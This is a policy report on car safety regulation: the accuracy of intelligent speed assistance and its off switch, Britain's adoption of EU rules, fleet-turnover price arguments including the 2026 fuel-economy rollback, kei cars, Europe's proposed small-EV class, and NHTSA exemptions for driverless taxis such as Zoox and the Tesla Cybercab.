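Accuracy by distance differs from accuracy by change of limit because most speed limit changes happen in and around towns, where each limit covers a short stretch. Suppose a 100 km drive has 40 changes and the car gets ten of them wrong, each for half a kilometer. It is wrong for 5 km, so it scores 95 percent by distance but only 75 percent by change of limit. Even if all ten mistakes fell on a 25 km urban stretch, the car would score exactly 80 percent by distance there and pass.

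A driver who meets ten changes of limit on a trip can expect one mistake at the BMW's error rate and two or three at the MG's. The mistakes are likely to recur at certain signs, so a commuter who passes one may get the same wrong warning every morning. In *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist*, Kia warns owners about dirty, bent or partly hidden signs, and about signs that stand between the main road and an exit.

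Only some misreadings cause false warnings. If the car shows 30 where the limit is 50, a driver doing 45 hears a false warning, but if it shows 50 where the limit is 30, the same driver is speeding and hears nothing. Thatcham's percentages combine both kinds of mistake with changes in the limit that the car missed altogether, so they don't measure how often drivers hear a false warning.

All three cars also displayed limits that Thatcham says do not legally exist in Britain, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. Adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and a distance from the vehicle ahead, can take its speed from the same reading. An error that would otherwise be a nuisance can then be dangerous, because the car may brake or accelerate sharply.

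### Would a stricter test cure the complaints?

Thatcham wants regulators to test intelligent speed assistance (ISA) systems wherever the speed limit changes. Its chief executive, Jonathan Hewett, says that a system that misreads limits "frustrates and distracts" drivers, "and they turn it off". Thatcham believes that better cameras, maps and ways of combining the two would make ISA accurate enough for drivers to trust.

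A stricter test would probably help. The gap between the BMW and the MG shows that the legal minimum is well below what carmakers can already achieve, and it should be easy to filter out a 100 mph limit in a country where no such limit exists. But the BMW passed the existing test comfortably and still got one speed-limit change in ten wrong. Road signs are partly to blame. In its rules, the Commission mentions missing, vandalized and badly placed signs, and urges governments to put up clearer ones.

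Improving accuracy also will not satisfy drivers who dislike correct warnings. Someone who habitually drives a little over the limit will hear more correct warnings as the system improves.

Safety ratings are changing faster than the law. Autocar reports that Euro NCAP, which publishes independent safety ratings for European buyers, used to check speed assistance over 60 miles of road and on a test track, and rated both cars' systems "adequate". It is moving to drives of about 1,200 miles in at least three countries. Carmakers that want a good rating will have a reason to exceed the approval test's requirements.

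### What is known about the safety benefit

In 2022 the European Commission forecast that the General Safety Regulation would save more than 25,000 lives and prevent at least 140,000 serious injuries by 2038. That is roughly 1,600 lives a year, or 7 percent of the almost 23,000 people who died on European roads in 2019. The forecast covers all of the regulation's measures, so ISA would account for only part of the benefit.

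Fleet World's *New government under pressure to adopt vehicle safety regulations* quotes the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, which is far more optimistic and says ISA should cut collisions by 30 percent. The two forecasts don't directly contradict each other, because the Commission's covers years in which most cars on the road still lack the equipment. But a 30 percent cut would require nearly every car to have ISA and most drivers to obey it, and a system that beeps once and then stops seems unlikely to achieve that.

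The Commission acknowledged in 2021 that it could judge ISA's effectiveness only once many cars had it. It therefore required makers to report what share of driving time or distance people drive with ISA on, how often they exceed the displayed limit, and how long they wait before switching the system off. National authorities had to pass on the totals in July 2024 and at least every six months for the next two years. These figures may be too favorable because makers can collect them from their own test fleets or from volunteer customers, and neither group is typical.

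Surveys are a rougher guide to how many people would leave ISA on, because accepting a system in a survey is easier than living with its warnings. IIHS's *Intelligent speed assistance protocol* (2026), a draft American rating, cites a 2025 survey in which more than 60 percent of US drivers said they would accept a system with audible and visual warnings, and about half said they would accept one that slowed the car.

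Makers' reports cover speeds and use but not crashes. Researchers could study crashes by using the phase-in. Between July 2022 and July 2024, only newly approved types had to have ISA, so they could be compared with older designs built in the same months, much as Maheshri and colleagues compared trims in Texas. The comparison would be imperfect because new types got other safety features at the same time and some older designs already had ISA. The Commission must report to the European Parliament by July 7, 2027, on how reliable and effective ISA has been, including its error rate in real driving, and may propose changes to the law.

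### What the off switch preserves and what it costs

The cost of intelligent speed assistance (ISA) affects buyers of cheap cars most, and the European Commission has separately proposed lighter rules for small cars. Drivers still keep nearly all their control on the road because they can ignore the warning, override the speed control by pressing the accelerator, or turn the system off.

An accurate warning also takes away no legal freedom, because the speed limit applies with or without it. Speeding endangers other people, so the argument about preventing harm to others applies far better to ISA than it did to the seat belt interlock. Drivers have a stronger complaint when they are obeying the law and the car warns them because it has misread a sign.

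The off switch reduces the safety benefit of ISA by more than the share of drivers who use the switch. Suppose ISA prevents 20 percent of speed-related crashes among drivers who leave it on, and the fastest fifth of drivers cause half of those crashes. ISA would prevent 20 of every 100 such crashes if everyone left it on, but only 10 if the fastest fifth switched it off. Speed assistance with an off switch mainly helps drivers who exceed the limit without noticing and does little about those who intend to speed.

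Removing the override would reach the second group, but today's systems are far from accurate enough for that. Their error rate of one in ten is tolerable only because the driver can overrule them. A car that could not exceed a misread 10 mph limit on a motorway would be a serious hazard. Even if the systems read every limit correctly, some drivers would occasionally need extra speed to get out of danger.

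### Britain's decision to follow

Within the United Kingdom, the European rules requiring ISA apply only in Northern Ireland, under a post-Brexit agreement, the Windsor Framework. Awan and Autocar both write, incorrectly, that ISA has been compulsory throughout the country since 2024. In January 2026 the Department for Transport's *Mandating vehicle safety technologies in GB type approval* (2026) proposed to extend 18 of the 19 European requirements to Great Britain, including ISA, which drivers could still switch off.

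The government confirmed the plan in July, according to Road Safety GB's *Government confirms plan to mandate new vehicle safety technologies* (2026). It left out the alcohol interlock connection because Britain has no wider program for using interlocks. It also gave makers longer to comply, so new types must have the equipment 12 months after the legislation comes into force, instead of six, and other new cars will follow later. The government still had to draft that legislation, so no mass-produced car would need ISA before the second half of 2027. *All new vehicles in Britain to be fitted with life-saving technology*, an announcement by the road safety charity Brake, says that all new vehicles will have the features "from next year", which is too early for most of them.

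Brake cites an estimate that the European package could prevent more than 1,700 deaths in Britain over 16 years. That is about 106 a year, or between 6 and 7 percent of road deaths in 2024. The Department for Transport, however, expects negligible costs for makers that also sell in the European Union, because they mostly build the same cars for both markets. If so, most of the lives saved would not be due to a British mandate either, because those cars would have had the equipment anyway.

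For the same reason, British buyers have had little practical choice of cars without ISA, although the law still allows makers to sell them. The mandate will have the most effect on cars that makers build to a different specification for Britain. Small-volume makers and individually approved imports will remain exempt.

Britain may later require owners to keep safety systems in working order, and the department has asked whether it should. *Vehicle safety plans confirmed*, by the BVRLA, the trade body for vehicle rental and leasing companies, reports that many respondents preferred to rely on existing measures such as the MOT, the regular roadworthiness inspection. A duty to maintain these systems need not affect the off switch, but it could stop owners from permanently disabling ISA.

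### Cars built to American standards

In August 2025 the European Union and the United States said in a joint trade statement that they intended to recognize each other's car standards. Full recognition would let carmakers sell cars in Europe that meet only the American rules. Europeans could choose from more models, and carmakers would save the cost of redesigning a car and testing it a second time.

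The European Transport Safety Council and other safety groups objected that Europe would admit less safe cars. American standards do not require ISA or emergency lane-keeping, and the American deadline for AEB that detects pedestrians is September 2029 at the earliest. Europe would also have to rely on carmakers to certify their own cars.

The statement did not itself change European law. The General Safety Regulation, as consolidated in August 2026, still requires manufacturers to show that all new vehicles are approved under European rules.

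ISA is a poor reason to keep American cars out, because drivers who dislike it can already turn it off. Pedestrian protection is a much better reason. European cars must have an enlarged area at the front that softens the blow to a pedestrian's head, and drivers cannot switch that off. Pedestrians would bear part of the risk of admitting cars without this protection, but would gain nothing from buyers' wider choice of models. The two governments could recognize each other's rules one at a time, starting with those that require nearly the same performance and excluding those that protect people outside the car.

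Likewise, if the United States unconditionally accepted cars built to European rules, Americans who wanted to turn off automatic braking could buy a European model.

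## Lighter rules for small and cheap cars

An off switch gives drivers back some control but does not make the car cheaper, and many opponents of mandates object to the price. They argue that required equipment makes new cars too expensive for some buyers, who then keep driving older, less safe cars. If enough people do this, a mandate could cause more deaths than it prevents.

### How a higher price delays safer cars

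When new cars cost more, fewer people buy them. Someone who puts off buying a new car also puts off selling the old one, so used cars become scarcer and more expensive, and other owners wait longer to scrap theirs. This slows the spread of every safety improvement in new cars, not just the one that raised the price. If sales fell permanently by 2 percent while the number of cars in use stayed the same, each car would have to last about 2 percent longer. If the average car on the road is 13 years old, that would add about three months to the average age.

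Let b be the share of deaths that a device prevents, s the share of new-car sales lost because of its price, and h the extra risk of death in an old car compared with a new one. The cars that still sell reduce deaths by b × (1 − s), and the old cars that stay in use increase them by s × h, so the delay cancels the device's benefit when s = b/(b + h). If old cars are involved in 50 percent more deaths per mile, a device that prevents 5 percent of deaths loses its whole benefit only if sales fall by about 9 percent.

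NHTSA's *SAFE Vehicles Rule*, a fact sheet on a 2020 fuel economy rule, gives a rough guide to these quantities. It predicts that cutting prices by more than $1,000 would sell 2.7 million additional vehicles through the 2029 model year, a little under 2 percent of nine years' sales. It also predicts 3,300 fewer deaths, or about 0.0012 per additional vehicle. That is about half of the 0.0024 deaths expected over 200,000 miles in this report's first worked example, so 50 percent seems a reasonable value for h.

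The table below applies that value to a $50,000 car, roughly the current average price in America, and assumes sales fall 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in price. The figures for real devices are NHTSA's estimates, rounded and not adjusted for inflation.

| Device | Added price | Deaths prevented if every car has it | Fall in sales | Share of benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device in the first worked example | $1,000 | 5% | 2% | 22% |
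| Stability control with antilock brakes | $479 | 10% | 1% | 6% |
| Rear camera | $140 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 70% |
| Improved AEB | $23 | 1% | 0.05% | 2% |

The price argument is therefore weak against stability control and AEB, but it has real force against a device like the rear camera, which costs a lot for the few lives it saves. Even for cameras, 70 percent is probably too high, because many drivers like a camera for parking, and buyers who think a device is worth its price have no reason to stay away.

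The assumed risk of old cars also favors opponents of mandates. Differences in age and habits between people who drive old cars and new-car buyers explain some of the deaths in old cars. Also, a 15-year-old car now usually has airbags and stability control, so it lacks far less of a new car's safety equipment than a 15-year-old car did in 2005.

### What safety equipment adds to the price

Americans bought roughly 750 million new cars and light trucks from 1968 to 2019. Simons and colleagues' total of just over $1 trillion for safety equipment and the fuel to carry it comes to about $1,350 per vehicle, of which about $750 is due to the standards.

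Recent cars carry more safety equipment than the average for those fifty years, but even twice the average cost would be only about 5 percent of a $50,000 price. By NHTSA's estimates, the mandates for stability control, rear cameras and better AEB add only about $120 per new vehicle, averaged over all sales, because most vehicles were getting much of the equipment anyway. Safety mandates therefore can't be the main reason new cars are expensive.

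The costs of safety rules matter more for cheap cars. On a $12,000 car, $1,350 is 11 percent of the price, and its buyers are likely to be more sensitive to price than the average buyer. A very small car may also need an expensive redesign to pass a crash test, or be unable to pass.

### The fuel economy rule of September 2026

The US government's most prominent recent use of the turnover argument was to weaken a fuel economy rule. Besides safety standards, NHTSA sets Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards, which require a minimum average miles per gallon across each maker's new vehicles. On September 28, 2026, the government cut the target for the 2031 model year from 50.4 to 34.9 miles per gallon, according to NPR's *The Trump administration weakens fuel efficiency standards for new cars* (2026). *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026) amends only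 NHTSA's fuel economy regulations, so it doesn't let any maker leave out a safety device.

The government nevertheless presents it as a safety measure. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *President Trump & Transportation Secretary Duffy Finalize “Freedom Means Affordable Cars” Initiative* says the rule will cut the average cost of a new vehicle by $1,300, save 1,900 lives and prevent more than 300,000 serious injuries "by encouraging new car sales". The car dealers' association likewise argued in its comments on the proposed rule that lower prices would get older cars replaced faster and give more people the latest safety improvements (NADA, 2026).

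The *Preliminary Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2025) for NHTSA's proposed rule models how price and fuel economy affect new-car sales, how those sales affect the price and number of used cars, and how far people drive. It compares the results with a "no-action" case in which the old standards stay, and counts safety effects from 2024 to 2050. If the final estimate covers the same 27 years, 1,900 lives is about 70 a year, or 0.2 percent of the deaths in 2025. The assumptions in the table above would give more than 1 percent for a $1,300 price cut, so the department's figure is not excessive if prices fall that much.

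But newer cars may not account for all the lives saved. A car that uses more fuel costs more to drive, so people drive less and have fewer crashes. That still prevents deaths, but drivers give up trips they would otherwise have taken.

The department's figure of 300,000 serious injuries is more doubtful, because most of them are probably minor. For the 2020 rule, NHTSA predicted 3,300 fewer deaths and 46,000 fewer hospitalizations, and its *More Safe, Clean, Fuel-Efficient Vehicles Will Be on Our Roads* put the reduction in injuries of all kinds at 397,000. In the same proportions, 1,900 fewer deaths would go with about 230,000 fewer injuries, of which only about 26,000 would require a hospital stay.

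### Would prices really fall by $1,300?

When the government proposed the rule in December 2025, it expected the rule to avoid a price increase of about $900, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. The final standards appear to rise slightly faster than the proposed ones, which should have reduced the saving. The rise in the estimated saving to $1,300 must therefore come mainly from changes in the analysis rather than from a looser rule.

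A bigger problem is that a July 2025 law had already abolished the fines for missing the old standards. Carmakers could then ignore those standards, so much of the price cut might have happened without the new rule. The number of lives saved depends on the price cut, so if half of the cut would have happened anyway, the rule would account for only about half of the lives saved.

Critics reply that drivers will spend more on fuel. In *Gutting Fuel Economy Standards Will Raise Drivers' Costs* (2026), ACEEE, a group that promotes energy efficiency, says the old standards would have saved owners an average of more than $600. It adds that the new target is below the 35.4 miles per gallon that new vehicles already reached in 2024.

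Subtracting $600 from $1,300 would not give drivers' net saving, because the $600 comes from NHTSA's 2024 estimate for the 2027 to 2031 standards, and the new rule also loosens those for 2022 to 2026. Gasoline has since risen to nearly $4.50 a gallon, which increases the lost fuel savings. But both the critics' figure and the government's assume that makers would have met the old standards. If makers would have ignored them, drivers lose little fuel economy and gain little from lower prices.

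The rule also harms other people through extra air pollution. NHTSA's preliminary analysis estimates the health benefits lost, but the department leaves that estimate out of its list of headline benefits. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Guts Mile-Per-Gallon Auto Rule* (2026) calls the rule illegal because the law requires standards at the "maximum feasible" level. Environmental groups were preparing court challenges, according to Law360's *NHTSA Fuel Economy Regs Overhaul Crushes EV Ambitions*.

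The turnover argument also applies to safety equipment, since buyers respond to a higher price whatever causes it. But removing a safety device, unlike removing fuel-saving technology, directly makes a car less safe. If a $1,300 price cut saves 70 lives a year, then at the same rate, removing the $23 AEB upgrade would save about one life a year through faster turnover, but lose the 360 lives a year that NHTSA expects the upgrade to save.

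### Kei cars in the United States

Kei cars are small Japanese vehicles built within strict limits on size and engine capacity. They make up 30 to 40 percent of car sales in Japan, according to an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner. Americans may import vehicles at least 25 years old even if the vehicles don't meet federal safety standards, so they can legally drive a kei car from the 1990s but cannot buy a new one with better protection.

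On December 3, 2025, President Trump said he had authorized Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy to approve production of kei cars immediately, and Duffy said the department had "cleared the deck" of rules against them. Covington's *Kei Trucks and US Regulation* (2025) explains that makers would need further regulatory steps before they could sell such vehicles for road use. When The Autopian, a car website, asked about this, the department sent remarks from an interview in which Duffy said it was still "in the process" of clearing the deck.

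The first result is the Kei-01, a truck that Toyota announced in November 2026 and plans to launch in the second half of 2027. It is about 11 feet long, just under five feet wide and limited to 25 mph (Rivers, *Does (Pickup) Size Matter?*, 2026). Toyota will sell it to fleets, such as those of farms, universities and delivery companies, and may consider limited retail sales later, according to TechSpot's *Toyota is reviving Scion with a tiny Kei pickup built in Indiana* (2026).

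Toyota designed the Kei-01 to meet FMVSS 500, a long-standing standard for low-speed vehicles, so the truck did not need a new rule. The standard requires basics such as lights, mirrors and seat belts, but not airbags or crash tests. Many states allow low-speed vehicles on some public roads, but not on highways. A kei car that can travel at highway speed must still meet the ordinary standards.

It is also unclear how cheap an American kei car would be. Toyota has not announced a price. The Autopian cites a price of $11,390 for a Honda N-One, a Japanese kei car, but expects tariffs to bring an imported one close to the price of a Nissan Versa, one of the cheapest cars then on the American market. Building kei cars in the United States would avoid those tariffs but raise labor costs.

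### How a very small car fares in a crash

Kei cars and trucks do poorly in Japanese crash tests even at low speeds, according to *Watch These Kei Truck Crash Test Videos* (Carter, 2026). In one test, a Daihatsu Hijet hits a flat wall at 50 km/h (31 mph). Hitting a solid wall is roughly like hitting an identical vehicle head-on when both are moving at that speed, so the test doesn't show how dangerous it is to hit a heavier one.

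When two vehicles collide head-on and stay together, each changes speed in proportion to the other's share of their combined weight, so the lighter one changes speed more. If an 1,800-pound kei car and a 4,500-pound pickup collide this way, each traveling at 30 mph, the kei car's speed changes by 43 mph and the pickup's by 17 mph. If two identical pickups collided at the same speeds, each would change speed by 30 mph. The kei car also has less room to absorb the impact.

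Most of the added risk therefore falls on people in the small car, while people in the other vehicle are safer than if they had hit a second pickup. This makes the liberty argument stronger for kei cars than for most exemptions, since buyers would mainly be accepting a risk to themselves. The argument is weaker for the Kei-01, because an employer buys the truck and an employee drives it. The 25 mph limit reduces the danger in many crashes but does not protect the driver from a faster vehicle coming from behind.

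Fleet turnover is a weak reason to exempt a faster kei car from the standards. A family with $12,000 to spend could buy a heavier used car with airbags and stability control. If the family instead bought a new kei car without that protection, it would be less safe, even though the fleet would turn over faster. Supporters of an exemption would have to show that the new cars are safer than the old ones they replace.

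### Europe's small electric cars

The European Commission has proposed a category called M1E for fully electric passenger cars below a set length. These cars would still have to meet today's safety requirements, but future ones would be delayed. The *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), sent to national governments in December 2025, is part of a wider package to simplify vehicle rules. The Commission intends to freeze the requirements for M1E cars for ten years to give makers certainty, according to Autocar's *European law makers firm up plans for new small EV class*.

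The freeze is not guaranteed. The European Parliament's summary of the package, *Simplification of technical requirements and testing procedures for motor vehicles*, says only that the Commission "will endeavour" to hold back new requirements. The proposal needs approval from the Parliament and national governments, and in July 2026 the EU was still working on the category, according to Car Revs Daily's *European EV Prices Won't Drop as They Are* (2026). M1E cars would belong to the ordinary passenger-car class and would have to meet all of its existing safety rules, as the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2025) acknowledges. The Car Revs Daily article is therefore misleading when it says the cars will be cheaper because they will have less safety equipment.

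The poor results of kei cars are therefore weak evidence about M1E cars, which must pass the same crash tests for approval as larger European cars. A battery also makes a small electric car much heavier than a kei truck, although the car would still be at a disadvantage in a crash with a large SUV. The added risk would come later, as the rules for other cars improved. If the EU had begun a ten-year freeze in July 2016, makers could have sold small cars until July 2026 without AEB, emergency lane-keeping or the enlarged area that protects a pedestrian's head.

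In *EU plan to freeze safety rules for small electric cars* (2026), ETSC warns of a two-tier safety system, with upgrades delayed until as late as 2036. It is especially concerned about cities, where pedestrians and cyclists make up a large share of those killed. Small electric cars will probably do much of their driving there, so freezing pedestrian protection rules would put much of the risk on people who don't benefit from the cars' lower price.

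The benefit to buyers is hard to estimate because nobody knows which requirements the freeze would postpone or what they would cost. Stable rules could still save makers money by letting them sell a design for longer before changing it. The plan is also an industrial policy. Autocar reports that each M1E car built in the EU would count as 1.3 cars toward its maker's carbon dioxide target, and S&P Global's *Reviving the European Car Market* (2025) quotes the Commission's president saying that Europe cannot let China and others conquer the small-car market.

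The Commission could keep much of the benefit by freezing only the rules that protect people inside the car. Buyers could then accept somewhat older protection for themselves in return for a lower price, and they could see from safety ratings what they were giving up. New rules that protect pedestrians and cyclists would apply to small cars at the same time as to all other cars.

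## Rules that require steering wheels and pedals in driverless cars

Makers of driverless taxis want to leave out equipment that only a human driver would use, such as brake pedals and mirrors, whereas makers of small cars want permission to leave out safety equipment. American standards still require much of the driver's equipment, so a company whose car has no pedals needs an exemption, a new rule, or NHTSA's agreement that the old requirements don't apply.

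### Standards written for a human driver

The Safety Act requires NHTSA to set performance levels and leave the design to makers. In its *Notice and Request for Comment* of December 2025, the agency admits that it sometimes fails to foresee new technology and creates barriers by accident. Its researchers have reviewed 81 federal standards, which the agency wrote assuming that a person would drive. The table lists the main obstacles and what NHTSA had done about each by the end of July 2026.

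| Standard | What a driverless car may lack | NHTSA's action |
|---|---|---|
| 102, transmission | Display of the selected gear | Proposed a change |
| 103 and 104, windshield | Defrosters, wipers and washers | Proposed a change |
| 110, tires | A "driver's side" on which to put the tire label | Proposed a change |
| 135, brakes | Brake pedal, and a parking brake worked by hand or foot | Proposed a change |
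| 101, controls and displays | Controls for a driver's hands | Announced a plan |
| 108, lights | Turn signals that cancel as the steering wheel turns back | Announced a plan |
| 111, rear visibility | Mirrors | Announced a plan |
| 126, stability control | A steering wheel for the test machine to turn | Announced a plan |
| 201 and 208, occupant protection | Sun visors and the warning labels on them | Announced a plan |

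NHTSA confirmed to Commercial Carrier Journal that no standard requires an accelerator pedal (*DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*). The steering wheel matters mainly because other requirements depend on it, such as those for turn signals and the stability control test.

FMVSS 135 requires a foot control for the main brakes, so a car without a brake pedal fails the standard even if it stops as quickly as any other. Its maker cannot truthfully certify that it complies. Federal law also forbids makers to introduce noncompliant cars into interstate commerce, so a company cannot avoid the problem by keeping its cars and selling only rides.

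These standards have not prevented driverless taxis. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, modifies ordinary cars and keeps their steering wheels and pedals, so it needs no exemption. In mid-2026 it gave more than 500,000 paid rides a week in ten American cities, according to The Next Web's *Trump DOT proposes dropping the brake pedal requirement for fully autonomous vehicles*.

The price of a steering wheel and pedals is probably a minor issue for a taxi company. Even if they added $1,000 to each car, that would cost 0.4 cents a mile for a taxi driven 250,000 miles. The bigger drawback is that a car with a driver's seat and a dashboard has less room for passengers and cannot easily seat them facing each other.

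### How exemptions work

NHTSA may exempt a maker temporarily if doing so is in the public interest, fits the aims of the Safety Act and meets one of four conditions:

- Complying would cause substantial economic hardship to a small maker that has tried in good faith to comply.
- The exemption would help the maker develop or test a new safety feature at least as safe as the standard requires.
- It would help the maker develop or test a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably reducing safety.
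- Complying would prevent the maker from selling a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as one that complies.

Except in hardship cases, an exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year and lasts up to two years, although the maker may apply to renew it. Americans buy roughly 16 million new vehicles a year, so 2,500 is about one in 6,400. The limit also makes each vehicle expensive. If designing a car and equipping a factory cost $500 million, the cost per vehicle would be $100,000 if spread over the 5,000 allowed in two years, compared with $1,000 over 500,000 vehicles.

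Limiting the number of cars makes sense for an experiment, because a hidden fault can then harm fewer people. The limit is harder to justify once the agency has found that a design is as safe as an ordinary car.

NHTSA has been slow to decide on applications. Nuro, a maker of small delivery robots, applied in October 2018 and waited until February 2020 for a decision, even though its low-speed vehicle carried no people. General Motors applied in 2018 for a car without a steering wheel and withdrew the application in 2020. It applied again in 2022 for the Origin, a taxi with facing seats, and NHTSA had still not decided when the company stopped work on the Origin in 2024.

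Transport Topics attributes that decision partly to regulatory uncertainty about the missing controls. General Motors had other reasons to stop. In October 2023, one of its driverless cars in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had struck, and California suspended the company's permit. The slow exemption process may have hurt the Origin, but the company's safety problems probably hurt it more.

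### Zoox's exemption

Zoox, which Amazon owns, first tried to do without an exemption by certifying in 2022 that its taxi, which has no steering wheel or pedals, met all the standards. NHTSA opened an investigation, and Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) describes a standoff of about two years before Zoox gave in. In August 2025 NHTSA let the company use its vehicles for research and demonstrations, according to Husch Blackwell's *NHTSA Grants First-Ever U.S. Exemption for Purpose-Built Robotaxi Fleet* (2025), but Zoox still could not charge for rides.

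Zoox applied for a commercial exemption on August 22, 2025 (Federal Register, *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption*, 2026). NHTSA took more than six months to publish the application for comment, and received 120 comments. NHTSA (2026) then exempted Zoox's taxi from parts of eight standards for two years, starting July 31, 2026. The process took a little over 11 months, even though the agency had already studied the vehicle for years.

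NHTSA granted the exemption on the ground that the vehicle is as safe overall as one that complies with the rules. To judge this, the agency checks, for instance, whether the vehicle stops in as short a distance as a car with a brake pedal. The comparison does not cover how well the computer drives. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes NHTSA's finding that "there are no performance requirements" for a system that replaces the driver, and that the agency cannot demand a higher level of safety when it decides on an exemption.

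No federal standard covers the driving that a driverless car does in place of a person. This gap arose because the federal government regulates how cars are built, while the states test and license the people who drive them.

However, NHTSA can attach conditions to an exemption. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* lists the main conditions for Zoox. Trained staff must always be available to assist the cars remotely. The cars may not operate in adverse weather, and children under eight may not ride without an adult. Zoox must report important software changes and submit monthly reports of events such as lane departures and traffic citations.

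NHTSA may also suspend the service, and it can order every vehicle to stop operating if it finds an imminent danger. This power is a "kill switch" like the one opponents of drunk-driving detection feared, but it applies to a company's taxis rather than to private cars.

Carrier Management reported that Zoox may not sell the vehicles to the public, so the exemption increases choice for passengers but not for buyers. Zoox had only 105 of the vehicles at the time, so the limit of 2,500 a year was not yet restricting it.

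### Tesla's Cybercab

On September 3, 2026, Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin, Texas, in the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals. Tesla plans to build millions of Cybercabs, so an exemption for 2,500 a year would be of little use to it. It instead certified that the car met every applicable standard, returning to an argument that Zoox had abandoned.

The next day NHTSA opened an audit of that certification, which covers about 1,000 vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Nearly 1,000 Tesla Cybercabs* (2026). The agency wants to know whether Tesla relied on its own judgment that some requirements do not apply to a car without a driver. In its announcement, NHTSA said it was rewriting the standards but the existing ones "remain in force" until it finishes.

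Tesla's argument seems reasonable for the tire label, since a car without a driver has no driver's side, but it is much harder to accept for the brakes. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) quotes the requirement for "a foot control", in a sentence that does not mention a driver. NHTSA would also have had little reason to propose in June an exception for driverless cars if the requirement already didn't apply to them.

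On September 10 NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests, which the company had to answer under oath. In one, NHTSA asked whether Tesla fitted temporary controls to certify the car. If Tesla did and then removed them, it may have broken the rule against disabling required safety equipment. Tesla asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA gave it until October 30. Tesla answered, but Rivers reports that the public version contains only one sentence, a statement that the whole file is confidential.

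Passengers and other road users cannot read the full answer, although NHTSA can. When Zoox applied for an exemption, anyone could read most of its case and object to it. A maker that certifies its own car doesn't have to explain itself to the public, even when its reading of the law is as unusual as Tesla's.

If NHTSA rejects the certification, Tesla could apply for an exemption for the cars it has already built, because in July the agency changed its rules to cover vehicles made before an exemption begins. Tesla could also add the missing controls. Its chair, Robyn Denholm, said in 2025 that the company would fit a steering wheel and pedals if necessary, and people have seen prototypes with them, according to CarScoops' *The Feds Might Let Robotaxis Skip The Steering Wheel* (2026). NHTSA might also change the standards before it finishes the audit, and Tesla could then build later Cybercabs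 legally without an exemption or added controls.

### What NHTSA has proposed

In *Removing Regulatory Barriers for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2019), NHTSA asked how it could test cars without manual controls against its crash-avoidance standards. In 2022 it adapted 13 standards on protecting people during a crash and defined "manually operated driving controls". The 2026 proposals use that definition to distinguish cars that a person can drive from cars that only a computer drives.

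The most important proposal, published on June 26, 2026, would change the brake standard. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, cars without manual controls would no longer need a brake pedal, but they would have to stop within the same distance as other cars. A car that a person can also drive would still have to meet all the existing requirements.

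Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes two proposed safeguards. Onboard systems would have to apply the brakes, so a car could not depend on an outside signal. The brake warning light, which today only the driver needs to see, would have to be visible from every seat. NHTSA extended the public comment period by 30 days, to late August.

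The other proposals are less important. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Modernization of FMVSS No. 102* would stop requiring a gear display in cars without manual controls, since nobody aboard selects a gear. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Modernization of FMVSS No. 110* would let manufacturers put the tire label on the left side of a car that has no driver's side. Few people could object to either change, but each needs its own rulemaking.

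NHTSA says in *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* that individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary" once it has finished amending its standards. Its list of standards to amend includes seven of the eight from which Zoox needed exemptions. It omits FMVSS 205, on window glass, so a vehicle like Zoox's might still need an exemption from that standard.

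### Why driving is harder to test than braking

A brake test easily meets the Safety Act's requirement that standards be objective. An engineer drives a car at a set speed on a set surface, applies the brakes and measures the stopping distance. Another engineer can repeat the test and get nearly the same result.

Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that, for cars without pedals, NHTSA would start measuring stopping distance when the computer sends the electronic command to brake. If the software takes a second too long to recognize a child in the road at 62 mph, the car travels about 91 feet farther, but it could still pass the brake test because that distance isn't counted. The agency acknowledges that its proposal doesn't cover whether a car brakes appropriately in a given situation.

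A test of driving has to include that judgment, and the right response depends on what other road users do. Failing to brake for a child may kill the child, but braking hard for a plastic bag may also cause a crash. NHTSA can test only a limited number of situations, and manufacturers may tune their software to those situations. NHTSA took two and a half years to write even the AEB standard, which covers little more than braking for a vehicle or a pedestrian ahead.

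Regulators could instead judge a system by its record on the road, but deaths are too rare for this to work quickly. At the 2025 average of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 270 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it was safer than average. A fleet with the average death rate would be expected to have three deaths over that distance, and its chance of having none would be about 5 percent.

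If each car drove 50,000 miles a year, a fleet of 2,500 would need a little over two years, but Zoox's original 105 vehicles would need 52 years. Minor crashes are more common, so they provide evidence sooner, but they are an imperfect guide to deaths. New software can also change overnight how the whole fleet drives, which makes the earlier miles less informative.

An automated driving system that works well in Phoenix may do badly in snow, so a standard would have to specify where and in what conditions the results apply. NHTSA's plan for a rule on "Automated Driving Systems (ADS) Performance Assessment" (number 2127-AM99 in the federal list of forthcoming rules) also covers this. The agency wants to identify the skills a system needs and find objective, practicable and repeatable tests for them.

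The plan is at a very early stage and has no legal deadline. Its first step is a request for public comment, which NHTSA scheduled for October 2026. NHTSA had already asked the public in December 2020 about regulating the driving system itself rather than the vehicle. In July 2026 it announced a three-year, $5 million research consortium to help develop the standards. If NHTSA waits for the consortium to finish, it could hardly issue a binding standard before 2030, while the brake pedal requirement might end within months.

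### Approval before sale in Europe, Britain and China

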